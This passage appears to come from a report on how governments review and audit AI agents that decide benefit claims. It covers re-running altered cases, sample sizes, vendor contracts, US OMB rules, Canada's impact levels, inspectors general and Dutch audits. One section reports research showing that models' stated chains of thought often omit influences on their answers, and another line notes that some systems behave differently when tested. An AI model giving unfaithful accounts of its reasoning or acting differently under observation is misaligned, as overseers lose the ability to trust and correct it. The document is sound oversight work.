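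The test is more useful when run on many cases. A reviewer could take 300 refusals of people without bank statements and add a plausible statement to each. If 180 become payments, the missing statement rather than lack of need accounted for about 60% of those refusals. She could then repeat the test with other proof, such as a shelter's letter or a landlord's notice. If only bank statements change the outcome, the agent has in effect made them a condition of "genuine hardship", a condition no minister chose. Landau and colleagues warn against this, using the example of a legal standard of "medical necessity", where the factors a system happens to consider should not become the only way to meet the standard.

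Changing an application to test how the agent responds can mislead a reviewer. If the reviewer adds a child without changing the household's size, the file contradicts itself, and the agent may react to that instead of the child. Changing one fact at a time can also miss a cause. If the agent refuses anyone who lacks either a bank statement or a tenancy agreement, and a man lacks both, supplying one changes nothing, so the reviewer has to supply both. Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test.

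A reviewer can use a re-run to find which facts affect a decision, but judging whether those facts should affect it takes a human. Canada's guide suggests having human experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results. The comparison is more reliable if the experts don't see the agent's answer first.

### Why stated reasons may not be the actual reasons

An agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in a text called a chain of thought. Australia's addendum suggests using this text to document how the agent reached its decision. Reviewers should keep the text, but they can't treat it as proof, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the decision.

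In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how often a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These percentages cannot be applied to benefit decisions, because the test used exam questions with planted hints and newer models have since replaced both systems. But they show that a fluent explanation can leave out something that changed the answer.

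Reviewers can check an agent's stated reasons by re-running a case with one fact changed. Suppose a refusal letter cites unproven income. If the reviewer adds proof of income and the agent refuses again, this time because of an unclear address, the first reason was at best incomplete. She can also test for factors that no letter mentions, for example by changing only an applicant's neighbourhood. If refusals rise, the neighbourhood affects the decision, which the agent's explanations probably would not have revealed.

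An expert on a panel that GAO convened suggested designs that let reviewers trace statements in an AI-written text back to the underlying documents. This helps reviewers catch invented facts, but it doesn't show whether a cited document affected the decision. For example, a refusal can cite a genuine tax record that played no part in the outcome.

### Systems owned by vendors

Agencies often buy models from companies, and they cannot show a reviewer what they have no right to see themselves. In November 2025 a British member of Parliament asked how public bodies can explain AI-driven decisions to citizens when the model is proprietary. In reply, the minister pointed to the transparency standard (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025), which only partly answers the question because its exemptions protect commercial interests.

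Landau and colleagues say that contracts should oblige vendors to make decisions open to challenge, and that vendors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. These aims conflict with secrecy less than it may seem, because a reviewer can re-run a decision without seeing the vendor's code. She has to send altered files to the same version of the system and read the results. But Landau and colleagues expect that advocates will sometimes have to examine methods, code and data with expert help, particularly when the government cannot justify an outcome in terms the person understands.

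The withdrawal of old models can obstruct a review as much as secrecy can. If applicants have six months to appeal and the vendor withdraws a model after three, some will challenge decisions that nobody can reproduce. The agency has to secure continued access to old versions when it signs the contract, because it has little bargaining power afterwards. Oklahoma's standard covers much of what else a reviewer needs. It requires contracts to set out the supplier's duties to support audits, and platforms to export logs and configurations in usable formats. Suppliers must also provide a "system card" that describes what the agent can do, its limitations, how they tested it and its known failures. The card is the supplier's own account, so a reviewer should check it against her own tests.

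Few agencies seem to have reached this point. Only one of the ten New South Wales agencies that auditors examined had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the often less powerful organisations that deploy their systems. An agency can therefore end up liable for a system it has no right to inspect.

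### How many files to read

Suppose that 1% of the hardship-payment agent's decisions are bad in a stricter sense than in the earlier tables, meaning that no reasonable official with the full file would have made them. That is 100 people a month. A reviewer draws files at random, and each has a 99% chance of being acceptable. The probability that she finds at least one bad decision among 300 is:

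1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that she recognises every bad decision she reads. If she recognises only half, the probability falls to about 78%.

An agent may still be making bad decisions even if a reviewer's sample contains none. If n randomly chosen files contain no bad decisions, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean files, that limit is 1%, so an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month could still be making nearly 100 bad ones.

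Measuring the rate takes many more files than detecting a problem. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the reviewer needs about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, she needs a sample of about 1,520 files. If she cares only about one particular month, she needs about 1,320, because each file she reads leaves fewer unread among that month's 10,000. With 300 files the margin is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the rate itself. At two hours a file, reading 1,520 files would occupy about 20 full-time staff for a month, almost as many as the 22 caseworkers who could have spent 20 minutes on every application. Four reviewers can read nearly as many files in five months, which gives about the same margin as long as neither the system nor the applicants change much over that time.

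Rare faults are even harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects 10 of 10,000 people each month, perhaps women whose shelter has no street address on the population register. Each of their files has a 97% chance of being left out of a sample of 300, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, a reviewer would need about 2,600 files and 35 staff. If she keeps drawing 300 a month, she reaches the same probability after ten months, by which time the fault has affected 100 people. Even if she draws an affected file, she may take it for an isolated mistake.

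These limits apply only to files that a person has to read, because computers can search all 10,000 records. If the agency stored the records in a searchable form, a reviewer needs only minutes to list every refusal of an applicant living in a shelter, but she has to suspect a problem with shelters first.

### Which files to read

Reviewers can draw files at random, choose those that seem most likely to contain errors, or follow complaints. Suppose again that 100 decisions in a month are bad. Sixty are refusals among the 500 applicants who had no bank statement, and the other 40 are payments to people who plainly did not need them. Suppose also that 150 people complain, 15 with good reason.

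| Selection | Files read | Bad decisions expected | Share of files that are bad | What the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 of all 10,000 | 3 | 1% | Most rare faults |
| Risk-based | 300 of the 500 without a bank statement | 36 | 12% | All 40 wrongful payments |
| Complaints | All 150 complaints | 15 | 10% | All 40 wrongful payments, and 45 wrongful refusals |

Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but it turns up just three bad decisions, too few to reveal much about their causes. Risk-based selection finds twelve times as many for the same effort. A reviewer who treated those files as a random sample would mistakenly conclude that the agent gets 1,200 cases a month badly wrong. If she looks only where she found errors last year, she will also find more there and miss any elsewhere, which will seem to confirm her choice of files. The danger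 is greater if she chooses files using the agency's own risk scores, since a fault that the agency doesn't know about will not raise a score.

Complaints come from people who know that something went wrong and have the means to say so. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Landau and colleagues say that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest decisions because of the paperwork, the time away from work and the shortage of free legal help. Applicants for hardship payments are in this group. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring challenges because a high rate may indicate a flaw. But a low rate isn't good evidence that decisions are sound, because applicants may have given up.

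A reviewer can combine random and risk-based selection if she records each file's chance of being chosen. She might draw 150 files at random from the 500 applicants without bank statements and 150 from the other 9,500. If a share a of the first group and a share b of the second are bad, her estimate for the whole month is:

(500 × a + 9,500 × b) / 10,000

In the example, her estimate averages 1%, which is the true rate, and she can expect to find about 18 of the wrongful refusals to study. But in slightly more than half of all months she will find none of the second group's wrongful payments, and her estimate will then be too low. She can keep complaints out of the estimate and use them as leads to follow up with searches and re-runs.

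All of this depends on the list from which the reviewer draws her sample. If the hardship-payment agent closes an application because the applicant did not send papers in time, the agency may count it as withdrawn rather than refused. Every sample of refusals would then miss the people hurt most by a demand for bank statements. The reviewer should draw the files herself from all applications received, after the month has ended, so that nobody at the agency can prepare the files she will read.

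## Review bodies inside the executive

An agency's own staff can examine an AI system before anyone outside knows it exists, and a central office can demand records from every agency at once. In the United States, that office is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president. Its current AI rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo.

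In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) describe both memos as binding guidance, because an agency that does not meet the requirements must stop using the system until it does. They found that the new administration kept most of the structure of the earlier memo, to which Friedler contributed. The binding requirements are procedural. An agency must test its system, assess the effects and offer appeals, but neither memo specifies which applicants the agency should pay.

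### Which systems get reviewed

The agency first decides whether a use of AI is "high-impact", since the rest of the procedure applies only if it is. A use qualifies when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including decisions on applications for critical benefits, so the hardship-payment agent would be presumed high-impact. To rebut that presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the agent does not meet the definition. The officer can reverse that conclusion at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

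Most disputes concern the words "principal basis". Suppose the benefits agency has caseworkers approve every refusal that the agent drafts, then argues that their judgement is the real basis for the decision. Under the memo, human oversight alone does not exempt a system. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, addresses the same problem in recruitment. In his view, AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the underlying record and can justify the result from it. But if officials in practice approve the output without that review, or record reasons that merely repeat the system's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. A caseworker with less than two and a half minutes per file would probably fail this test,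 but the agency that set that pace also applies the test.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried about how much they leave out. He pointed out in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets a job, without having to meet the minimum safeguards. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classed 12% of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four they classed as high-impact. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

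Her test would also cover many minor tools. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classed ELITE, a lead-generating tool from Palantir, as not high-impact partly because it outputs only standardised address data. Such data can still matter a great deal to the people who live at those addresses.

### Assessment, internal review and waivers

Before launching a high-impact system, an agency must complete an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessing it. An independent reviewer, who must work within the agency but must not have helped develop the system, then checks the assessment for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk.

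On the scale of powers, this reviewer can inspect and recommend. If she writes that the agency never tested the hardship-payment agent on people without bank statements, the official has to receive the comment but can sign anyway, and the public may never learn of it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has agencies state in their inventories whether an independent review took place, but the question is multiple choice and there is no field for what the reviewer found. According to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), the chief AI officer or an advisory board did the evaluation under the Biden memo. Opening the task to other staff makes it easier to find a reviewer, but she may be junior to the official who signs.

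Each large agency must also have an AI governance board. The deputy head of the agency chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and its members come from offices such as budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates AI policy, but the memo does not give it an express veto over individual systems. Agencies can give their boards more to do. Langevin reports that at the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, requests for waivers go to both the board and the chief AI officer.

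A waiver exempts a system from one or more of the minimum safeguards. The chief AI officer can grant one after finding in writing that a safeguard would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. If it keeps the system secret, it must still publish the number of systems with waivers and the number of requirements waived for each.

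Departments can allow waivers of their own rules. DHS forbids staff to deny government benefits based solely on AI output, but a revised directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including prohibitions. Law and governmentwide policy still apply, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum safeguards without a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The benefits agency could therefore try the hardship-payment agent in one town before finishing its assessment. The agency decides how long a pilot may last.

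### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems that lacked them. They had faced a similar deadline under the Biden memo in December 2024, but OMB granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of 227 uses that agencies had identified as affecting rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). OMB first reviewed each agency's reasons and its plan for limiting the risk in the meantime. Independent evaluation was among the requirements that agencies most often wanted more time for. The main text of the 2025 memo provides for waivers but has no procedure for extensions.

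For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories.

| Agency | What it reported around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use, and any use that failed the standards paused or discontinued |
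| State | One high-impact pilot retired, and no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Non-compliant uses removed, but no completed independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled as not high-impact, and another still short of the requirements |
| Energy | Two uses relabelled as not high-impact, and one waiver |

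The Energy Department's waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Hardly any other agency reported using a waiver. Agencies may have found the safeguards manageable, or they may have avoided needing waivers by relabeling systems or calling them pilots, either of which takes less paperwork than a waiver.

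DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. It retired a tool, in use since 2019, that scored noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It also moved a licence-plate analysis tool back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on its safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It replaced the high-impact label on a border identity tool and removed the safeguard information without giving a reason. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that DHS gave the least explanation for the change that most needed it. He also credited DHS for moving an airport-screening tool up to high-impact.

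The deadline changed what agencies disclosed and ended some uses of AI. Its effect on the systems that stayed in operation is less clear. An inventory entry can show that an agency reports having done a test, but readers would need to see the test itself to judge its quality.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces human decision-makers, so it applies even when an official makes the final choice. The agency completes a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores the system and assigns it one of four levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. The agency must publish the result.

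Higher levels require more safeguards. From level II, the agency must get a peer review from a qualified expert, who may be an official elsewhere in government, an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government management.

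A wrongly refused hardship payment might leave a family without heating for a week, which points to level II, or without a home, which points to level III. At level III, the hardship-payment agent could no longer decide cases alone. The score thus settles a question that the American memo leaves open to argument, though the agency still fills in the questionnaire. The peer reviewer can criticise the system but cannot stop it. Unlike the American internal reviewer's criticism, hers is available to outsiders, at least in summary, so they can ask the agency what it did about it. However, the agency chooses her and may prefer someone it expects to be sympathetic.

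### Two models for a central reviewer

Governments already have central offices that review other departments' work without doing it for them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews draft regulations. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to send it their significant drafts with an analysis of costs and benefits. OIRA can return a draft with written reasons, and the agency then decides whether to revise it, abandon it or argue for it.

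OIRA review comes close to direction. OIRA cannot issue a regulation itself, but it can keep an agency from issuing one, because the agency normally cannot publish until OIRA finishes its review. The president settles any dispute that the two cannot resolve, and agency heads know that the president can usually dismiss them. OIRA rarely returns a draft formally, since most changes are negotiated during the review, and an agency may accept wording it dislikes to get the draft released.

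The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has less power. Since 2015 its members, a mix of Commission officials and outside experts, have examined the impact assessments behind major proposals. They judge whether the evidence supports the analysis and leave the choice of policy to the commissioners. A negative opinion normally sends the department back to revise its assessment. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2020, a proposal with two negative opinions could go forward only if a designated vice-president put it to the commissioners, who could still adopt it. Negative opinions cause delay and also some embarrassment, because the Commission publishes them and its critics can quote them.

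A similar office for AI could review the hardship-payment agent's instructions, test results and impact assessment before launch. If it found that the agency had tested the agent only on complete applications, it could return the assessment and ask for a test on 500 incomplete ones, without saying how many of those applicants the agent should pay. If the launch had to wait for the office's approval, the office would have some binding power, as OIRA does. If the minister could go ahead after publishing the office's objections, it would be closer to the European board.

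Both models depend on the text staying the same after review. An AI agent can change whenever the agency rewrites its instructions or the vendor updates the underlying AI model. M-25-21 requires procedures for reassessment after a "significant modification", a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading, but the agency decides whether a change qualifies. A central reviewer could instead keep a fixed set of test applications and run them after every update. If 40 of 500 outcomes changed, the reviewer would have a reason to reopen the review.

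### When the reviewer and the reviewed share a chief

Internal reviewers work for the people whose plans they may delay. Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer promotes the use of AI, sets up independent reviews, oversees compliance and grants waivers. A White House fact sheet from April 2025 described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", as MeriTalk (2025) reported. OMB, which receives the reports on waivers, has also told agencies to speed up AI adoption.

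Suppose the benefits agency's chief AI officer has promised to launch the hardship-payment agent by March and save the work of 22 caseworkers. In February the independent reviewer asks for two more months of tests. The chief AI officer could conclude that the delay would impede critical operations and waive the testing requirement. She would have to give written reasons and publish a summary, but nobody without a stake in the launch would have to agree. A reviewer who expects a waiver may ask for less testing.

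Defenders of internal review can reply that insiders get access earlier and hear more. A reviewer inside the benefits agency can read the test results while the design is still easy to change, whereas an outside body often arrives after the first 10,000 decisions. Developers may also admit doubts to a colleague that they would hide from someone who publishes reports. Aghion and Tirole's model, in which subordinates tell less to a boss with different aims, offers some indirect support for this. The timing argument is strong, while the candour argument is plausible but hard to test, because frank comments that stay inside an agency leave no public trace.

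A government can reduce the reviewer's conflict of interest while keeping her early access. She could report to an official with no responsibility for adoption, and someone other than the chief AI officer could decide on waivers. Publishing her comments a few months after launch would preserve some privacy during development while letting outsiders see which warnings the agency had rejected. She would also need time and expertise, because even an independent reviewer is of limited use if she cannot run tests. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers have dedicated technical staff while others hold the post alongside unrelated duties, and expects small agencies to struggle most.

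### Inspectors general

Most US federal agencies also have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency. A 1978 law places inspectors general under the general supervision of the agency's head, but in most agencies the head cannot stop them from starting or finishing an audit. They report to Congress as well as to the agency. They can inspect, publish and recommend, but they cannot order an agency to change a decision.

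The independence of these review bodies matters most when an agency has classified its own system. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its AI inventory. Its inspector general later examined a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, for which the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir. The inspector general concluded that the pilot was a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, and the agency had not convened its governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency agreed to all six recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close them only after seeing evidence that the agency has carried them out.

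An inspector general can also check whether the paperwork behind an inventory exists. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. The inspector general could report these gaps, but only the IRS or its superiors could switch the systems off. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). That is seven months after the deadline for agencies to stop using systems without the required safeguards.

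Inspectors general are still part of the executive, and the president can remove them. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice, including the one at the Small Business Administration. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but declined to order reinstatement.

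## Audit institutions

Almost every country has a national auditor, and ministers normally cannot stop the auditor's work or dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome report. Members of parliament use the auditor's reports to question ministers.

### What a national auditor may examine

National auditors check whether a public body's accounts are correct (financial audit), whether it followed the law (compliance audit), and whether it used public money economically, efficiently and effectively (performance audit).

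Each May, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) presents the House of Representatives with an annual audit of the ministries that covers accounts, legality and results. In *Serious problems implementing government policy at 3 ministries* (2025), it concluded that ministers were reporting few policy results and that three ministries had serious problems in their operations. The Court is not a court of law and cannot reverse a ministry's decisions. The audit institutions of France and Italy do have judicial powers over officials who mishandle public money, but those powers don't extend to deciding who should receive a benefit.

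Dutch auditors class a payment as an error if it broke the rules, and as an uncertainty if the minister cannot show that it followed them. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the May 2026 report on the Ministry of Justice and Security, reports €195.5 million in errors and uncertainties about legality at the ministry's executive agencies, about 4.5% of the total in their accounts. Of this, €49.5 million arose because agencies had no written proof that suppliers had delivered what they were paid for. An agency with poor records can therefore fail an audit even if all its payments were correct, which gives a benefits agency a reason to keep good records of its decisions.

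Many national auditors are not allowed to question the merits of policy. The United Kingdom's National Audit Act 1983, for example, lets the auditor examine how well departments use their resources but not whether their policy objectives are good. Voters can remove the politicians who set those objectives, but not the auditor. An auditor who took sides on policy would also lose the trust of the parties that disagreed, and would find it harder to get every party to accept unwelcome facts.

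Auditors can assess much of a policy without judging its aims. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Court why it had not recommended whether Dutch government organisations should have one digital workplace or two. The Court replied in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that it makes no recommendation because the choice is political. But its auditors had compared prices and found that an account without a laptop cost about €1,500 a year from one government supplier and about €3,000 from the other. The Court had no explanation for the difference. It also judges how well ministers carry out their policies. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) rates the government's export controls as only moderate and asks for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for them.

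An auditor of the hardship-payment agent could likewise report that applicants wait six weeks for a decision, or that the agent paid €30,000 to people living abroad, but not that €4 million a month is too little.

### The Dutch audit framework

Auditors need criteria to test against, but the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own. It asked all the ministries what algorithms they used, and they reported many dozens, most of them relatively simple. The Court then developed a framework with experts inside and outside government and used it to analyse three algorithms in detail. The Court's *Understanding algorithms*, published in January 2021, sets out the framework's five perspectives.

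| Perspective | What auditors check | A question about the hardship-payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Whether the agency has set a purpose, assigned responsibilities and monitored the results | Who answers for a wrongful refusal? |
| Model and data | Whether the algorithm works as intended, on sound data and without bias | Does the agent refuse people from some neighbourhoods more often? |
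| Privacy | Whether the agency uses personal data lawfully and collects no more than it needs | Does the agent need three months of bank statements? |
| IT general controls | Who can open or change the system, and whether the agency can restore it | Who can rewrite the agent's instructions? |
| Ethics | Human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explanation | Can a refused applicant understand the letter? |

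Auditors do not score ethics separately, because each ethical principle is tied to risks under the other four perspectives. Most of the framework concerns the arrangements around an algorithm, so an agency could restrict access, write a privacy assessment and appoint a responsible manager without anyone checking whether a particular applicant should have been paid.

### Nine algorithms, six failures

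In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, its first full test of the framework, which covered nine algorithms at nine organisations. The auditors chose algorithms that strongly affected people or businesses and seemed most likely to be misused. They also wanted a range of policy fields and technical types, from decision trees to image recognition. Because they selected for risk, their results cannot be used to estimate what share of all government algorithms would fail.

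They also considered only algorithms in current use, so they dropped two they had initially selected. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, had piloted one to spot misuse of personal care budgets, but the health minister halted the pilot because a national rollout required a change in the law. The other was a risk model that the Dutch benefits department had used from 2013 to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and the data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), adds that the department needed more staff to check applications after it stopped using the model.

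For each algorithm, the auditors answered the framework's questions and scored the risk that remained after the organisation's precautions. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element. The table combines the Dutch report with the English account by the Netherlands Court of Audit.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed: no clear agreements with the supplier, no privacy assessment, no check for bias, weak IT controls |
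| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed: no documented controls on the outsourced work, weak IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias, no privacy assessment, more data than needed, weak IT controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Screens businesses' applications for pandemic support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
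| Benefits department | Helps to decide housing benefit applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps to decide state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps to decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Met the requirements |
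| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Met the requirements |

The IT failures were basic. Six organisations did not know whether only the staff who needed access could open the data or change the algorithm. The identity office could not tell which features its supplier's software used to assess a photograph, so it could not rule out that the software rejected people of some nationalities more often. In most cases, though, the auditors could examine the models and explain in outline how they worked.

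Four of the nine algorithms made some decisions automatically, and all four were technically simple. The two complex ones, for photographs and crime prediction, only supported staff. The hardship-payment agent, unlike any of the nine, is both complex and able to make decisions, so the audit is weak evidence that the same methods would work on the agent.

The auditors studied the pandemic support scheme, known as TVL, most closely. When a business applied, the algorithm compared its figures with other government data, such as its tax returns. If the risk looked low, for example because the sum was small and nothing suggested abuse, the system approved the application automatically and the business received the money within five days. The algorithm never refused an application itself. It sent the remaining files to an official, with a note about missing or contradictory data, and the official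 decided whether to pay.

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used its experience with earlier applications to improve new versions of the algorithm. But it had not analysed how its awards differed from what businesses applied for, so according to Algemene Rekenkamer nobody could tell whether it was approving and refusing the right applications. The summary table above lists the agency's failure under IT controls, although a business wrongly refused support would probably have cared more about the missing analysis.

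The Court sent a draft to the state secretary for digitisation, who asked experts in the ministries whether the six failing algorithms could responsibly stay in use. The experts judged that the algorithms could stay in use while the organisations worked on the faults. Several organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. The Court replied that it had drawn its criteria from existing law and standards, and called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

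### From nine algorithms to 433 systems

Seventy government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they were using or had used 433 AI systems (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). They were still experimenting with 167 and had ended 141, and DutchNews (2024) put the number in regular use at 120. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. They did not know whether 35% of the systems in use, roughly 42, were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals in advance. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

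About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on the public. Others affected people more directly. The Employee Insurance Agency, which pays unemployment benefits, used AI to predict who would have no income once a benefit ended so that it could offer them support. In NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024), Ewout Irrgang of the Court explains why the missing assessments matter: "You can only control the risks when you know them."

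The organisations reported these figures themselves. Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that the EU's AI Act gives them an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. Slides on the count by van Noordt (2024) quote an organisation that had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk before classifying them properly, and expected to relabel some later. The organisations also said that 58% of the systems they had ended had performed as expected or better. Some of those systems had ended for lack of staff or money to develop them further, but the organisations may also remember the systems as better than they were.

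In its May 2026 report on the justice ministry, the Court went back to testing a single algorithm, the police software iTrechter. The software compares data from sensors, such as roadside cameras that read number plates, with profiles of criminal behaviour and produces a "hit" when a vehicle matches one. Officers choose which hits to follow up, and need more than a single hit before they can use police powers. The auditors tested the software against 48 risks from the 2021 framework and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year.

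The police had not carried out the legally required privacy assessment, and for about half of the profiles examined they had not explicitly justified their use of personal data. Algemene Rekenkamer told the parliamentary committee that the police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking profile flags one group more often than others. The police did not track what happened after a hit, so the auditors could not establish how many hits officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. As with pandemic support four years earlier, the auditors could describe the safeguards in detail but not the results.

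### Audits of whether governments are ready

Other national auditors have begun by examining their governments' preparedness for AI rather than individual AI decisions. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European association of national audit institutions, published a joint study on this in March 2026. Israel's auditor led the work, and the others came from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

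In a parallel audit, each institution examines its own government using shared questions. The twelve institutions chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, staff and language technology. They turned these into more than 92 yes-or-no, numerical and open-ended questions, and worked from May 2024 to December 2025. Some auditors could not get answers to every question. Differences between the countries also complicate comparison. Switzerland, for instance, may have a strategy for its federal administration but not for the nation as a whole.

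EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) reports that every country it covered had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines and fewer than half could identify a clearly defined AI budget. All the countries relied on outside cloud providers and were short of AI experts. Governments were adopting AI faster than they could show its results. Many reported productivity improvements from their AI projects, but their performance measures focused on efficiency and often neglected service quality, model performance and risk.

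The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) describes the same results more bluntly, reporting that AI had not yet significantly improved service quality, speed of decisions or cost. The two accounts are compatible if the reported improvements were small or unproven, but governments that mostly measure efficiency cannot determine whether this is so. Neither account tests whether AI systems decided people's cases correctly, which was not the purpose of the study.

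In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an AI accountability framework in June 2021, five months after the Dutch one. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests procedures for checking an agency's answers. Under performance, for example, auditors ask whether the agency defined measures of success and tested the system against them. These questions relate more directly to outcomes than questions about passwords do, but the agency still does the testing. Much of GAO's later work on AI, including its May 2026 report on the Small Business Administration, has been about inventories and management. In July 2025, GAO reported that generative AI uses at selected agencies had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

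Parliament needs to know whether an agency has anyone capable of running an AI system before the system makes thousands of decisions. Readiness audits can check this, and they cost much less than rereading case files. But a government can do well on strategy, budget and staffing while its systems wrongly refuse people.

### Auditors who test decisions

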